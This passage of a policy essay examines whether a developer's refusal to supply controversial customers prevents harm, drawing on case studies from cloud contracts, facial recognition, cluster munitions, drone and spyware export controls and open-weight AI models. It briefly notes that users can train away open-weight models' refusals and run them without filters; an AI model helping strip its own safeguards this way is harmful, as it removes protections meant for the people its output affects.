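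According to an Israeli finance ministry analysis, the government could use "any service that is permitted by Israeli law", as long as it did not infringe copyright or resell the technology. This any-lawful-use standard was agreed more than four years before the Pentagon made one its general policy. The Israeli agreement also goes further by taking away the supplier's power to leave, whereas OpenAI says it can end its Pentagon contract if the government breaks the terms.

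Google disputes this account, saying that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern Nimbus and that Israel agreed to follow them. The leaked documents indicate that the companies agreed to "subordinate" their standard terms to Israel's demands. We can't settle the disagreement without the full contract. The digital rights group EFF argues that, in practice, both companies have carried on as usual, although Google had identified the risks in its own assessments before it signed.

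Israeli officials wanted these terms because they feared that employees, shareholders or foreign courts would push the companies to cut Israel off over human rights abuses in the occupied territories. A customer that anticipates a refusal can choose permissive suppliers years before a strict one turns it away. Globes reported that Microsoft, which did not win a place in Nimbus, had not agreed to let security forces use its technology so extensively.

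If Unit 8200's recordings did end up under Nimbus terms, the new supplier could not withdraw its services as Microsoft did, even if another investigation found misuse. The unit would then clearly face less restraint than it did with Microsoft. But Ynet described the army's cloud as separate from Nimbus, so the terms may not apply.

Since the cutoff, Microsoft has become stricter. It is strengthening the human rights checks it does before signing national security contracts, and it now lets employees report concerns anonymously, according to Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF’s use*. The head of its Israeli business left in May 2026 after an internal inquiry into work with the defense ministry. The ministry's contract comes up for renewal at the end of the year, and Globes reported that both sides wanted to continue on a smaller scale.

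### The 2020 halts on police facial recognition

Three technology companies withdrew or withheld facial recognition from police within four days in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM told Congress on June 8 that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition and condemned the technology's use for mass surveillance and racial profiling. On June 10, Amazon suspended police use of its Rekognition software for a year. Microsoft said the next day that it would not sell the technology to American police until a national law governed it. Amazon extended its suspension indefinitely in 2021.

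The police lost little from these refusals. Microsoft said it was not selling facial recognition to American police departments at the time, so it had no current work there for another supplier to take over. Police forces could also buy from specialists such as NEC and Idemia, which had supplied them for years.

Clearview AI is the best-known alternative. It built its database by copying billions of photos from social media and other websites without asking the people in them. The New York Times reported in January 2020 that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using Clearview in the previous year. The company later claimed more than 3,100. Clearview's growth began before the three halts, so it doesn't show that police forces left Amazon for Clearview. No good public count exists of how many did.

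A police force that made this switch would have gained a more intrusive tool. Rekognition compares a face with a collection that the customer supplies, such as a sheriff's booking photos, while Clearview can search for anyone whose picture it has found online. The main known limits on Clearview came from courts and regulators. In a 2022 settlement under Illinois's biometric privacy law, the company agreed not to sell its database to most private companies in the US and to stop serving Illinois police for five years.

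Microsoft's record also shows why it is hard to label a whole company strict or permissive, since a company may refuse customers in one market and replace a supplier that withdrew from another. Microsoft reportedly took over Maven work that Google had dropped, and it kept selling to armed forces after it ruled out American police as customers for facial recognition.

### Textron, Elbit and the cluster shell

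Cluster munitions scatter small bomblets over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. A 2008 treaty bans them, but the US and Israel never joined it. On August 30, 2016, the American manufacturer Textron announced that it would stop making them by March 2017 (Abramson and Jensen, 2016, *Textron to Halt Cluster Bomb Production*).

Textron attributed the decision to "reduced orders" and the difficulty of getting government approval in the "current political environment", not to moral objections. That May, the Obama administration had suspended transfers of cluster munitions to Saudi Arabia after evidence of civilian casualties in Yemen. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States* notes that the American military last budgeted for new cluster munitions in 2007, and that American companies had since made them only for foreign buyers. Orbital ATK,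 the other remaining American producer, also declared that it had ended production, according to Stop Explosive Investments' *Last remaining U.S. producers declare having ended cluster bomb production*.

In September 2025, the Pentagon signed a $210 million contract for new cluster shells with Tomer, an Israeli state-owned company. Human Rights Watch (2026) said the purchase would further weaken the norms that protect civilians from these weapons. But Tomer did not take over Textron's work, because Textron had made a bomb for aircraft and Tomer makes an artillery shell. No successor to Textron's bomb is publicly known.

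The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* (2026) traces a closer replacement inside Israel. IMI Systems, then state-owned, had developed a cluster shell called the M999, which the American military began testing in 2017. In 2018 Elbit Systems, a private company, bought IMI. Investors in countries that had signed the treaty objected, so Elbit canceled the shell and pledged not to build any cluster weapons. Also in 2018, Israel set up Tomer and placed no limits on its cluster weapon production. The US Army then adopted the M999 as the XM1208.

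Elbit's refusal may have been incomplete. A 2024 army publication lists the company as a production partner for the shell despite its pledge, and Elbit did not immediately respond to The Intercept. If Elbit still supplies parts, its refusal moved the contract to another company, but Elbit still does some of the work.

A government can create a supplier for a product it wants badly enough. The pressure that had moved Elbit would be much harder to apply to Tomer, because a state-owned company has no foreign shareholders to please. Tomer also pays the Israeli government half of its profit as a dividend, so its owner gains from the sale.

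The harm is harder to compare. The army wants fewer than 1% of the new bomblets to fail, but there is no public data on how they perform in combat. The maker of an earlier Israeli model claimed a rate of hazardous duds below 0.1%, but researchers who examined strikes in Lebanon found that about 10% had failed to explode. Older American cluster munitions were often defective too. In 2017, the Pentagon relaxed its rules so that it could keep using them until it had enough safer ones, and the Biden administration later sent some of the older ones to Ukraine.

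So a customer may respond to a refusal by using an older and more dangerous product that it already owns. The break-even formula leaves out this possibility because it assumes refused work either goes to another supplier or stops. An army that lost access to a reliable AI model might likewise go back to an older one that makes more mistakes.

The cluster shell also shows how much an estimate can depend on when it is made. Elbit's refusal would have looked fairly effective in 2019, when the company had dropped the shell and the Pentagon had not yet placed its large order. But the Pentagon bought the weapon from Tomer about seven years after Elbit pulled out.

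### How contract terms change who bids

Companies that dislike a customer's terms may never bid, so refusals are only part of selection. In *Opening up Military Innovation*, Sabrina Howell, Jason Rathje, John Van Reenen and Jun Wong studied how terms affect bidding, using data from a US Air Force program that funds research at small companies. In conventional competitions, the Air Force specified what it wanted, while in newer, open ones, companies could propose any technology they thought it might use. Because both kinds ran at the same time, the economists could compare who applied to each.

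The open competitions drew younger, smaller companies with fewer existing ties to the military. To measure the effect of winning, the economists compared applicants whose scores fell just above the funding line with those just below it. Companies in these two groups should be similar apart from the award. Winning an open competition made a company more likely to attract venture capital and more likely to see the military adopt its technology. Winning a conventional competition had neither benefit, but it did make a company more likely to win further awards from the same program. The economists also found evidence that openness mattered beyond its effect on who applied.

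The study shows that the Pentagon can change its pool of suppliers within a few years by changing how it buys, but it did not test limits on use. The open competitions gave companies more freedom. Because an any-lawful-use clause reduces that freedom, one might expect it to shrink the pool by an amount that depends on how many companies care about the clause.

Andrew Bowne's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, suggests that many AI companies would put up with terms they dislike. Bowne surveyed decision-makers at AI companies and then interviewed some of them. The respondents saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its contract rules, which he considers among the biggest obstacles to working with it. They wanted contracts that were collaborative, flexible, open to negotiation and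 quick to sign, and disliked fixed requirements and rules not found in the commercial market.

The Pentagon's condition that suppliers allow "any lawful use" is a fixed requirement of this kind. It may have deterred some companies that never announced a decision, but the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements show that the department still had enough suppliers.

### How many suppliers it takes

The Pentagon has far less choice when it buys conventional weapons. Its 2022 report on competition in the defense industry counted five leading aerospace and defense contractors, down from 51 in the 1990s. Over the same period, the number of tactical missile suppliers fell from 13 to three, and the number of companies making fixed-wing military aircraft from eight to three. With so few companies left, one refusal could delay a program for years.

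Even when most suppliers are likely to refuse a piece of work, a customer with many to choose from will probably find one that accepts. If each remaining supplier has a 70% chance of refusing and decides independently, the chance that two suppliers both refuse is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, which leaves the customer a 51% chance of finding a replacement. That chance rises to 76% with four suppliers and 94% with eight.

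Suppliers influence one another. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all acted in the same week in 2020, and investors pressured several makers of cluster munitions at once. Linked decisions make it more likely that every supplier refuses, which lowers the replacement rate. They can also raise the rate if companies see a rival accept a contract and decide that they can't keep refusing.

The AI industry currently looks more like the crowded market than the missile market. That could change if the cost of training leading models drives some developers out. The Pentagon would then find it harder to replace a developer that refused, but it would also have more reason to force the remaining developers to serve it, as it threatened to do with Anthropic.

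### Estimating the replacement rates

Most of these customers keep their work secret, so the evidence supports only rough estimates. The table lists Textron and Elbit separately because they made different weapons.

| Refusal | Who did the work afterwards | How soon | Was the successor less constrained? | Estimated replacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | Reportedly Palantir, and perhaps Microsoft and Amazon | By December 2019, nine months after the contract ended | On paper, yes | Probably close to 1 |
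| Microsoft, Unit 8200, 2025 | Unconfirmed; sources named Amazon | The data moved before the cutoff | Yes, if the Nimbus terms apply | Probably close to 1 for storage, unknown for AI services |
| IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, police facial recognition, 2020 | Clearview AI, NEC, Idemia and others | At once, since they were already selling | Clearview was; the others are unclear | Probably high, but there was little work to replace |
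| Textron, cluster bombs, 2016 | No known successor | Not applicable | Not applicable | Apparently low, mainly because demand had fallen |
| Elbit, cluster shells, 2018 | Tomer, possibly with Elbit's help | About seven years until the large American order | Yes | Low at first, close to 1 in the end |

These estimates probably overstate how often customers replace a supplier that refuses, because they draw on famous cases, and a refusal is more likely to become famous if a rival takes over the work. If the customer quietly drops the project, journalists may have no contract or source to work from. Suppose customers replaced the supplier in 50 of 100 refusals, and the press covered 40 of those cases but only five of the other 50. Press reports would then show a replacement in 40 of 45 cases, or 89%, when the true figure was 50%.

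Secrecy can also hide replacements. Google tried to conceal its part in Maven by working through ECS Federal, and the public learned of the Unit 8200 recordings only through a leak. A company that takes over refused work has good reason to be just as secretive.

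## What do export markets for dual-use technology show?

Governments have long stopped their companies from selling dangerous goods to certain foreign buyers, and some of those buyers have gone to other countries. Dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military or repressive uses, therefore have a longer record of refused sales than AI does. The record is mixed. Many countries bought armed drones from China when the US would not sell them, but little of China's lead in surveillance AI is due to American refusals.

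### How an export control differs from a usage policy

Export controls and usage policies both lead sellers to turn away some buyers and attach conditions to other sales. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* (2017) lists what American law restricts, including weapons, dual-use goods, some nuclear materials and missile technology. A company generally needs a government license to export a controlled product.

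An export control binds every seller in the country, including those willing to make the sale, so a refused buyer has to look abroad. A usage policy binds only the developer that wrote it, and the Pentagon had a much easier search because several other American developers were willing to replace Anthropic.

A government also has more power than a company to enforce its conditions. American officials check how foreign buyers use some exported drones, and buyers need permission to transfer them. If a buyer breaks the rules, the US can cut off spare parts and ammunition. Anthropic, by contrast, could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude on its classified networks.

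Officials who design these controls have to ask whether buyers can get the same goods elsewhere. American rules call this foreign availability. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, foreign availability exists when a country can actually get an item of comparable quality from a non-American source, in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. The test resembles an estimate of the replacement rate, but it also covers quality.

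Under the Code of Federal Regulations, goods ordinarily don't count as available from abroad if the only foreign source is a country that cooperates on controls and sells them only under license. A second producer doesn't help a buyer if both producers refuse to sell. The Export Administration Act of 1979, which Congress largely replaced in 2018, said that foreign availability "should be eliminated through negotiations and other appropriate means whenever possible" (U.S. Code, 2014). The act also directed the president to try diplomatic alternatives before imposing controls when buyers could switch to foreign goods at little or no cost.

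### Armed drones

The US was slow to export armed drones mainly because of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement that the US and six other countries set up in 1987. The regime now has 35 partners and is meant to limit the spread of vehicles that could deliver nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) explains that partners should have "a strong presumption to deny" exports of drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. This rule covers the American Reaper, although the drones of 1987 mostly flew one-way missions and were more like missiles than the Reaper is.

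China began selling armed drones while these limits restricted US sales. *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020) counts three countries with armed drones before 2011: the US, the United Kingdom and Israel. Another 18 acquired them between 2011 and 2019, 11 of them from China. In the same period the US exported armed drones only to France.

Nine of China's 11 customers were not democracies when they first acquired the drones. Horowitz and colleagues found that, over the whole period, non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones. Their academic study, *Who's Prone to Drone?*, also links the rise in purchases by non-democracies to China's entry into the market.

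China attached fewer conditions to drone sales than the United States did. From 2015, American policy required buyers to follow international humanitarian and human rights law, and not to use the drones for unlawful surveillance or force against their own people. A retired Chinese general said one of China's main advantages in selling arms was that it made no demands about other governments' internal policies. China is not a partner in the Missile Technology Control Regime, but it agreed in 1992 to follow the regime's guidelines, and it says its export models fall just below the limit.

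This fits the selection effect well, since the customers with the weakest checks at home bought from the seller with the fewest conditions. But the figures don't show how many of the 11 had asked the US first, and some would have chosen China anyway. The Cipher Brief describes Chinese drones as popular for their low prices as well as their unrestricted delivery. The Takshashila Institution's *The Sky’s the Limit* (2025) notes that the drones sell widely although they are not the best in speed or weapons load.

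Some buyers of Chinese drones still wanted American ones. Einhorn, Liu and colleagues (2021) reported in *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You* that the United Arab Emirates used Chinese drones in Libya and Saudi-led forces used them in Yemen. Yet Saudi Arabia asked the US for more than 100 Reaper-type drones in spring 2025. The Chinese drones may not have matched the American ones in quality, but they were good enough to carry out airstrikes, and the harm depends more on that than on whether the buyer was satisfied.

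Turkey became another major supplier even though it belongs to the missile regime. Its best-known model, the Bayraktar TB2, carries far less than 500 kg, so the presumption of denial doesn't apply to it. In 2019, during Libya's civil war, Turkey rushed TB2s to the government in Tripoli, along with pilots and training. The Emirates were flying Chinese drones for the other side. Both sides had armed drones even though American restraint had kept them from getting Reapers.

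The US later loosened its rules. In July 2020, the first Trump administration reclassified drones that fly slower than 800 km/h as less sensitive, which removed the presumption of denial. The Biden administration kept the change. In September 2025, the State Department began reviewing drone exports case by case, much as it reviews fighter jet exports. According to Reuters (2025), this opened the way for the large Saudi order.

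In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs dual-use controls, dropped the license requirement for exporting some short-flight commercial drones to most members of a multinational export control group. It cited the drones' "broad foreign availability" as a reason. The law firm Steptoe reported that a further rule in August raised a key threshold for stricter controls from 30 minutes of flight to three hours.

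Drone customers therefore first bought from a permissive seller, and the strict seller then loosened its limits, partly because of foreign competition. Both processes could also affect AI. The loosening began about nine years after China entered the market. Whether the loosening does harm depends on who buys. A government that would otherwise have bought Chinese drones may face more restrictions if it buys American ones with conditions attached. But Horowitz and colleagues expected American sales to speed up the overall spread of armed drones, so some new buyers would be countries that would otherwise have had none.

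### Surveillance AI

China also leads in exports of surveillance AI, and governments with weak democratic checks are important customers. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) used company announcements and news reports from 2008 to 2021 to identify 1,488 international deals for facial recognition technology among the 100 largest economies. Chinese companies made 238 of these, with buyers in 83 countries, and American companies made 211, with buyers in 57.

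A country might buy surveillance AI from China because it buys a lot of technology there. To allow for this, the economists compared the deals with trade in 16 categories of other advanced products, such as those used in robotics and genomics. China's advantage over other exporters in selling to a given country was 47 percentage points larger for surveillance AI than for these products.

The economists then compared types of buyer. Relative to its sales of other advanced products, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. For American exports, the difference was close to zero. The averages below, which don't adjust for wealth or distance, show a similar contrast.

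| Importing countries | Average deals with Chinese companies | Average deals with American companies | Average deals with all exporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 mature democracies | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18.2 |
| 52 autocracies and weak democracies | 2.2 | 0.8 | 8.5 |

The pattern may exist because American companies refused to sell to repressive governments, which then bought from China. Of the 23 American companies in the data, three (IBM, Microsoft and Google) had announced bans on some such sales, the first in 2018. If the bans had driven buyers to China, the pattern should have been weak or absent before 2018.

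China's tilt towards autocracies and weak democracies existed before the American export bans. When Beraja and colleagues used only deals made before 2018, the tilt was about 17 percentage points, although the estimate was less certain. American sales leaned more towards mature democracies before the bans than over the whole period, the opposite of what we would expect if the bans had turned repressive governments away. The economists concluded that restrictions on American exports don't explain the pattern.

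Their test can't fully rule out the selection effect. It leaves out more than half of the deals and covers only bans that companies announced. A company that quietly declined a request from an autocrat would not appear in the data. American companies might also have hidden embarrassing sales, though the economists got similar results when they compared China only with exporters other than the US.

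The evidence on price is thin because the economists knew the value of only about 5% of deals. Among those, the median contract was worth about $22 million for both Chinese and other exporters. The economists could not test whether Beijing subsidized sales to friendly autocracies, but they tested whether countries that received Chinese aid were more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI and found no sign of it.

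Autocracies and weak democracies were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in a given year for each standard deviation of additional unrest. Their imports did not rise before the unrest, and they did not buy more American surveillance AI or more of China's other advanced products. Mature democracies showed no such response.

Chinese companies may have had a better product for suppressing unrest. Police forces in China had bought surveillance AI partly for that purpose, and had given the companies government data, such as street-camera video, to train their algorithms. A repressive government could therefore prefer Chinese surveillance AI even if American companies were equally willing to sell, unlike in the drone market, where the strict seller had the better technology. Many of China's surveillance AI sales probably didn't replace American ones.

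American suppliers also show little sign of having restrained their customers. When autocracies and weak democracies imported American surveillance AI during unrest, the quality of their elections tended to fall, as it did with Chinese imports, although the estimate for American imports was less certain. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that the technology caused the decline in either case. But moving a customer from a permissive seller to a strict one does little good if the customer behaves the same way.

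### Commercial spyware

Spyware lets a government break into a phone and read its messages or switch on its microphone. In November 2021, the US Commerce Department added NSO Group, the Israeli company behind the spyware Pegasus, and Candiru, a smaller Israeli vendor, to its Entity List. The listing restricted what American companies could supply to NSO but did not forbid anyone from buying Pegasus.

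The listing still hurt NSO, because lenders and possible buyers of the company became wary. In 2022 the American defense contractor L3Harris dropped talks about acquiring NSO's technology after the White House objected. That year NSO cut about 100 jobs and said it would concentrate on customers in NATO countries. Israel tightened its controls soon after the American listing. The Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported that the government cut the number of countries to which Israeli companies could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37, leaving out Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Morocco.

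Governments could already buy from other vendors. In December 2021, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found two kinds of spyware, Pegasus and Cytrox's Predator, on the phone of Ayman Nour, an exiled Egyptian politician. Different governments appeared to be operating them. Predator belonged to Intellexa, a group of companies that worked largely from Europe, where Israel's export licenses did not constrain them.

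India is the clearest reported case of a buyer looking for a substitute. The Financial Times reported in March 2023 that Indian officials wanted spyware with a lower profile than Pegasus and were prepared to spend up to $120 million. Intellexa was among the vendors under consideration. India has never confirmed that it used Pegasus, and no public evidence shows which product it chose, if any.

The US then also penalized rivals, adding Intellexa and Cytrox to the Entity List in July 2023 and imposing financial sanctions on Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, and several Intellexa companies in March 2024. The security company Recorded Future saw activity from the Predator spyware drop after the sanctions, but by September it had found new servers and signs of customers in countries including Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Another Israeli vendor, QuaDream, reportedly closed in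 2023 after Citizen Lab and Microsoft exposed its spyware.

We can't calculate a replacement rate from this case because most buyers keep their contracts secret. The case suggests that action against one vendor mainly helps its rivals, while action against several can raise costs across the whole market. It also shows that a vendor's location matters, since Israel could stop NSO from selling to Saudi Arabia but had little control over a competitor operating from Athens.

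### Communications satellites

In the 1990s, American satellite makers helped China investigate failed launches of rockets carrying their satellites. Congress feared that this advice could also improve Chinese missiles, so from March 1999 it placed commercial communications satellites under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the rules for exporting weapons. The controls covered nearly every customer. A European satellite with a single controlled American part now needed State Department approval, even if the customer was a television company in a friendly country.

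European manufacturers saw an opening, and the French-led company now called Thales Alenia Space designed what the industry called an "ITAR-free" satellite, one without controlled American parts. Chinese rockets began launching these satellites in 2005, about six years after the rules changed. Ordinary commercial customers also had reason to prefer a supplier that could avoid the American paperwork.

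Industry estimates generally put the American share of commercial satellite manufacturing at around three-quarters or more in the 1990s and between a quarter and a half by the mid-2000s, depending on the measure. American manufacturers blamed the US arms export rules (ITAR) and spent years lobbying against them.

People disagree about how much of the fall the rules caused. The telecommunications boom collapsed soon after 1999, which eliminated many satellite orders. European companies were also merging and improving with their governments' support. The market is also small. If customers worldwide order 20 large satellites in a year, each contract is worth five percentage points of market share, so a few wins by one manufacturer can look like a trend.

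The substitute was also less independent than it seemed. In 2013, the American supplier Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million over unlicensed exports, including electronic parts that had gone into satellites sold as ITAR-free. Thales Alenia Space then gave up the product line. For several years, China's access to these satellites had apparently depended in part on American components. A customer that seems to have replaced a strict supplier may still rely on it indirectly.

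Congress relaxed the law in 2013, and most commercial satellites returned to the lighter dual-use rules the next year, although exports to China remained forbidden. The 1999 rules had heavily burdened harmless buyers, some of whom bought elsewhere. An AI developer that forbids only a few uses should avoid most of this problem. But it could lose ordinary customers in the same way if its approvals are slow or its rules are so vague that customers can't tell what it will refuse.

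### Open-weight AI models

A developer of an open-weight model can't refuse anyone once the model is public. It may attach a usage policy to the download, but it can't monitor or switch off people's copies. Users can also train away many of the model's refusals. The standard definition of open-source software, summarized in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), doesn't allow a license to discriminate against any group or field of use. Many open-weight licenses don't meet that definition, but their restrictions are nearly impossible to enforce against a foreign army.

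In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at an institute of the People's Liberation Army, had used an early version of Meta's Llama model to build ChatBIT, a military chatbot for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Meta's terms banned military use, and the company called this use unauthorized but had no way to stop it. Within days, Meta announced that it would let American national security agencies and their contractors use Llama.

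Armed forces also use open-weight models with the developers' approval, as the Pentagon reportedly did with Nvidia's Nemotron after dropping Claude. Such models appeal to a customer that has just publicly fought with a supplier, because no company can later withdraw them or change their terms.

How well these models can substitute for the best closed ones depends partly on how far they trail them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in time by looking up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open-weight model's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

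The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. That is probably the more relevant figure for the Pentagon, which is unlikely to put a Chinese model on its classified networks, though a foreign police force may not object to using one.

Other measurements suggest a wider gap. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer gap in cybersecurity, an area that matters to armies and intelligence agencies. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public data and eight to ten months on those with private data. Developers can tune a model to public tests, so private ones may better indicate how it handles unfamiliar work.

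How much a gap of a few months matters depends on the task. Once an open-weight model can link purchased location records to names, a customer who needs that done has no need for a better model. A closed developer's refusal then delays the project by at most a few months, plus the time needed to install the model. In a contest such as breaking into a defended network, the customer needs to be better than its opponent, so a model that is always six months behind could leave the customer at a lasting disadvantage.

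Open-weight models also change the break-even replacement rate for refusing a customer. If the customer in the earlier example turns to an open-weight model instead of the permissive developer, removes its refusals and runs it without filters, the model prevents none of the harm. The break-even rate then falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

The threshold doesn't show how likely customers are to switch in this way. Large open-weight models need expensive hardware and skilled staff, and many agencies would rather pay a company to run a model for them. A small police department could struggle to run one without that help, while a major army could hire a contractor.

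### What makes replacement quick or slow

The number of producers matters less than whether at least one good producer is willing to sell. Five countries (Israel, the US, Turkey, China and Iran) accounted for about 94% of the military drone transfers that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute recorded from 2001 to 2023. The market was concentrated, but buyers that the US refused still obtained drones. In AI, a single public release of a capable open-weight model can supply any number of refused customers.

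A worse substitute slows replacement only if it can't do the disputed task. Chinese drones were worse than Reapers but still changed who could launch an airstrike. For AI, it is therefore more useful to test a fallback model on the use that the strict developer refused than to measure its average performance. A model that is three months behind in general could still be adequate for sorting surveillance data, while one that is good at most office work could be too unreliable to select targets.

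Products that need regular servicing are harder to replace and easier for a supplier to control. An army that buys Reaper drones needs American parts, and a customer of NSO's Pegasus spyware needs new ways into phones whenever Apple or Google fixes the flaws that the spyware exploits. If the supplier withdraws support, the product gradually stops working. Customers depend even more on the supplier of a closed AI model that runs on its developer's servers, because the developer can cut off access at once. An open-weight model keeps working for as long as the customer maintains its computers, although it falls further behind newer models.

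Servicing also affects how quickly a new supplier can take over. Turkey sent pilots and trainers to Libya along with its drones, so Tripoli's forces could use them almost immediately. The Pentagon took months to move away from Claude, partly because of its own security reviews.

Sellers acting together can delay a buyer's search for another supplier more than any single refusal can, provided that the group includes the sellers that matter. The 35 partners in the Missile Technology Control Regime could not keep armed drones scarce, because China was outside the regime and Turkey sold models below its limits. Spyware vendors faced more pressure once the US and Israel had both tightened their rules, but some vendors were outside Israel's jurisdiction. AI developers could try a similar approach with a no-undercut rule, under which members would agree to at least consult any member that had refused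 a buyer before supplying that buyer themselves. The rule would do little about customers that can make do with models already free to download.

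## Should a strict developer refuse such customers, or serve them?

People involved in the Anthropic dispute gave four answers to this question. They disagree about values, about how often another supplier replaces one that refuses, and about whether anyone can enforce a limit on an army.

### Refuse a use because it is wrong

Amodei wrote on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the Pentagon's request, and gave a different reason for each of its two limits. He called mass surveillance of Americans incompatible with democratic values, even where it is legal. He doubted that the models were reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and wrote that Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that put American troops and civilians at risk. He said the Pentagon had not accepted the company's offer to help make such systems more reliable.

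Neither reason depends on what other developers do. Amodei acknowledged the Pentagon's right to choose contractors closer to its own vision and offered to help it move to one. A developer that hoped to prevent surveillance by withholding its model would have little reason to make that offer, because helping the Pentagon switch raises the replacement rate. The offer makes more sense from a company that objects to taking part itself, which is a rule-based position that philosophers call deontological. Consequentialists instead judge an act by its results.

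The Google employees who signed the 2018 letter against Project Maven reasoned similarly. They wrote that Google should not be in the business of war, and that the work was no less risky for Google because Microsoft and Amazon were also involved.

Anthropic's refusal was narrow. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) reported that the company was staying in the talks, but that the Pentagon's latest wording had "made virtually no progress" on the two uses. One objection to refusing is that it does not help people under surveillance if another company's model analyzes their data instead.

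### Serve the customer and limit it from inside

OpenAI wants to serve such customers because "the US military absolutely needs strong AI models", especially as potential adversaries build AI into their systems. It said it had stayed out of classified work until its safeguards were ready. It thinks a supplier with its own filters and cleared staff can check for itself whether the customer respects the limits, which a company that has left can't do.

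OpenAI also hoped to improve relations between the Pentagon and the AI industry. It asked the department to offer every developer the same terms and to try to settle with Anthropic. It also told the government that it opposed the supply-chain risk designation. It agreed to join a Pentagon working group with other developers and cloud companies, where it could argue for limits.

The best evidence for this approach is the March 2 amendment, in which the Pentagon accepted a ban on deliberately tracking Americans through purchased data. The Pentagon had reportedly been much less willing to promise Anthropic this. R Street Institute's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem* cites an Axios source who said that the final offer to Anthropic would have let the government collect and analyze Americans' location data, browsing history and financial information. If that is right, OpenAI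 obtained a written restriction that Anthropic could not get.

But OpenAI may have got that clause partly because Anthropic had refused. The Pentagon had just cut off Anthropic's model, which its classified work depended on, in a public fight over surveillance. It therefore had good reason to reassure people about its new supplier. A developer that negotiates quietly might get less if no rival has refused.

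### Let elected government decide

The Pentagon has maintained that private companies should not be able to restrict military operations, according to a Reuters report relayed in Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argued that the people most accountable to Americans, rather than "profit-seeking corporations", should set the terms of war.

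His colleague O’Neill (2026) added in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* that operational control "can't rest with a private permission structure" when lives are at stake. The D.C. Circuit majority took a related view, leaving the balance of risks to the president and the defense secretary. In its April ruling, the court stressed that the case involved "vital AI technology during an active military conflict".

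Thayer accepts that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business", but he rejects a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". By that standard, a developer that simply declines military work does nothing wrong. OpenAI's arrangement should worry him more than Anthropic's did, because OpenAI says it can block prompts on the Pentagon's closed networks and Anthropic could not.

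Accountability also requires the public to know what its government is doing. Voters can't judge a classified surveillance program they have never heard of. Where the law is unsettled, as it is on purchased data, the department's own lawyers decide what is legal.

### Trust neither, and bind both by law

In *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026), Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, a security expert who has long written about surveillance, argue against relying on either side. They find Amodei's stand admirable but "primarily posturing", because Anthropic knew what it was getting into when it partnered with the Pentagon and Palantir.

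They also see a commercial motive. The leading models are so similar that users prefer the top one to a lower-ranked rival only about six times out of ten. A reputation for trustworthiness therefore helps sell a model, and they think Anthropic's reputation may well be worth more than the contracts it lost.

Sanders and Schneier don't expect refusals to keep AI out of war. The Pentagon had already deployed dozens of open-weight models, so it would have had options even if every large technology company had turned it down. Autonomous weapons are also older than today's AI. The Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends American ships against missiles, dates from the 1980s. They argue that if the public finds mass surveillance or autonomous warfare unacceptable, it needs laws that restrict the military. They also want stronger legal protection for companies that the government pressures.

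A law has the advantage of covering every American supplier. But a developer that gets a request from the Pentagon tomorrow can't wait for Congress to pass one, so it still has to choose among the other three answers.

### Does competition wear down a supplier's ethics?

The argument "If we refuse, someone worse will do it" combines a prediction about rivals with a moral claim that only results matter. People who make this argument often also complain that a supplier with scruples can't survive in a competitive market.

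Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, tested that complaint with a mathematical model in which suppliers care about the consequences of what they sell. They pay special attention to customers who benefit when a supplier behaves badly, such as dictators buying weapons. They find, surprisingly, that tougher competition doesn't change how ethically each supplier behaves, as long as prices can adjust.

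Suppose an AI developer is considering a safeguard that its customers dislike enough to want $3 off each unit in return. The developer's managers value preventing the harm at $4 a unit. If they add the safeguard and cut the price by $3, customers are as well off as before and buy the same amount, and the managers consider themselves $1 better off on every unit. Competition affects how much the developer sells and what it can charge, but not this $1 gain.

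The algebra is short. Let *a* be the strength of the safeguards, *p* the price and *c* the cost of each unit. Customers' dislike of the safeguards is worth φ(*a*) in money, so demand *D* depends on *p* + φ(*a*). The safeguards benefit society by *W*(*a*) per unit, and the managers give that benefit a weight of α. In a simplified version of the model, they maximize

(*p* − *c* + α*W*(*a*)) × *D*(*p* + φ(*a*)).

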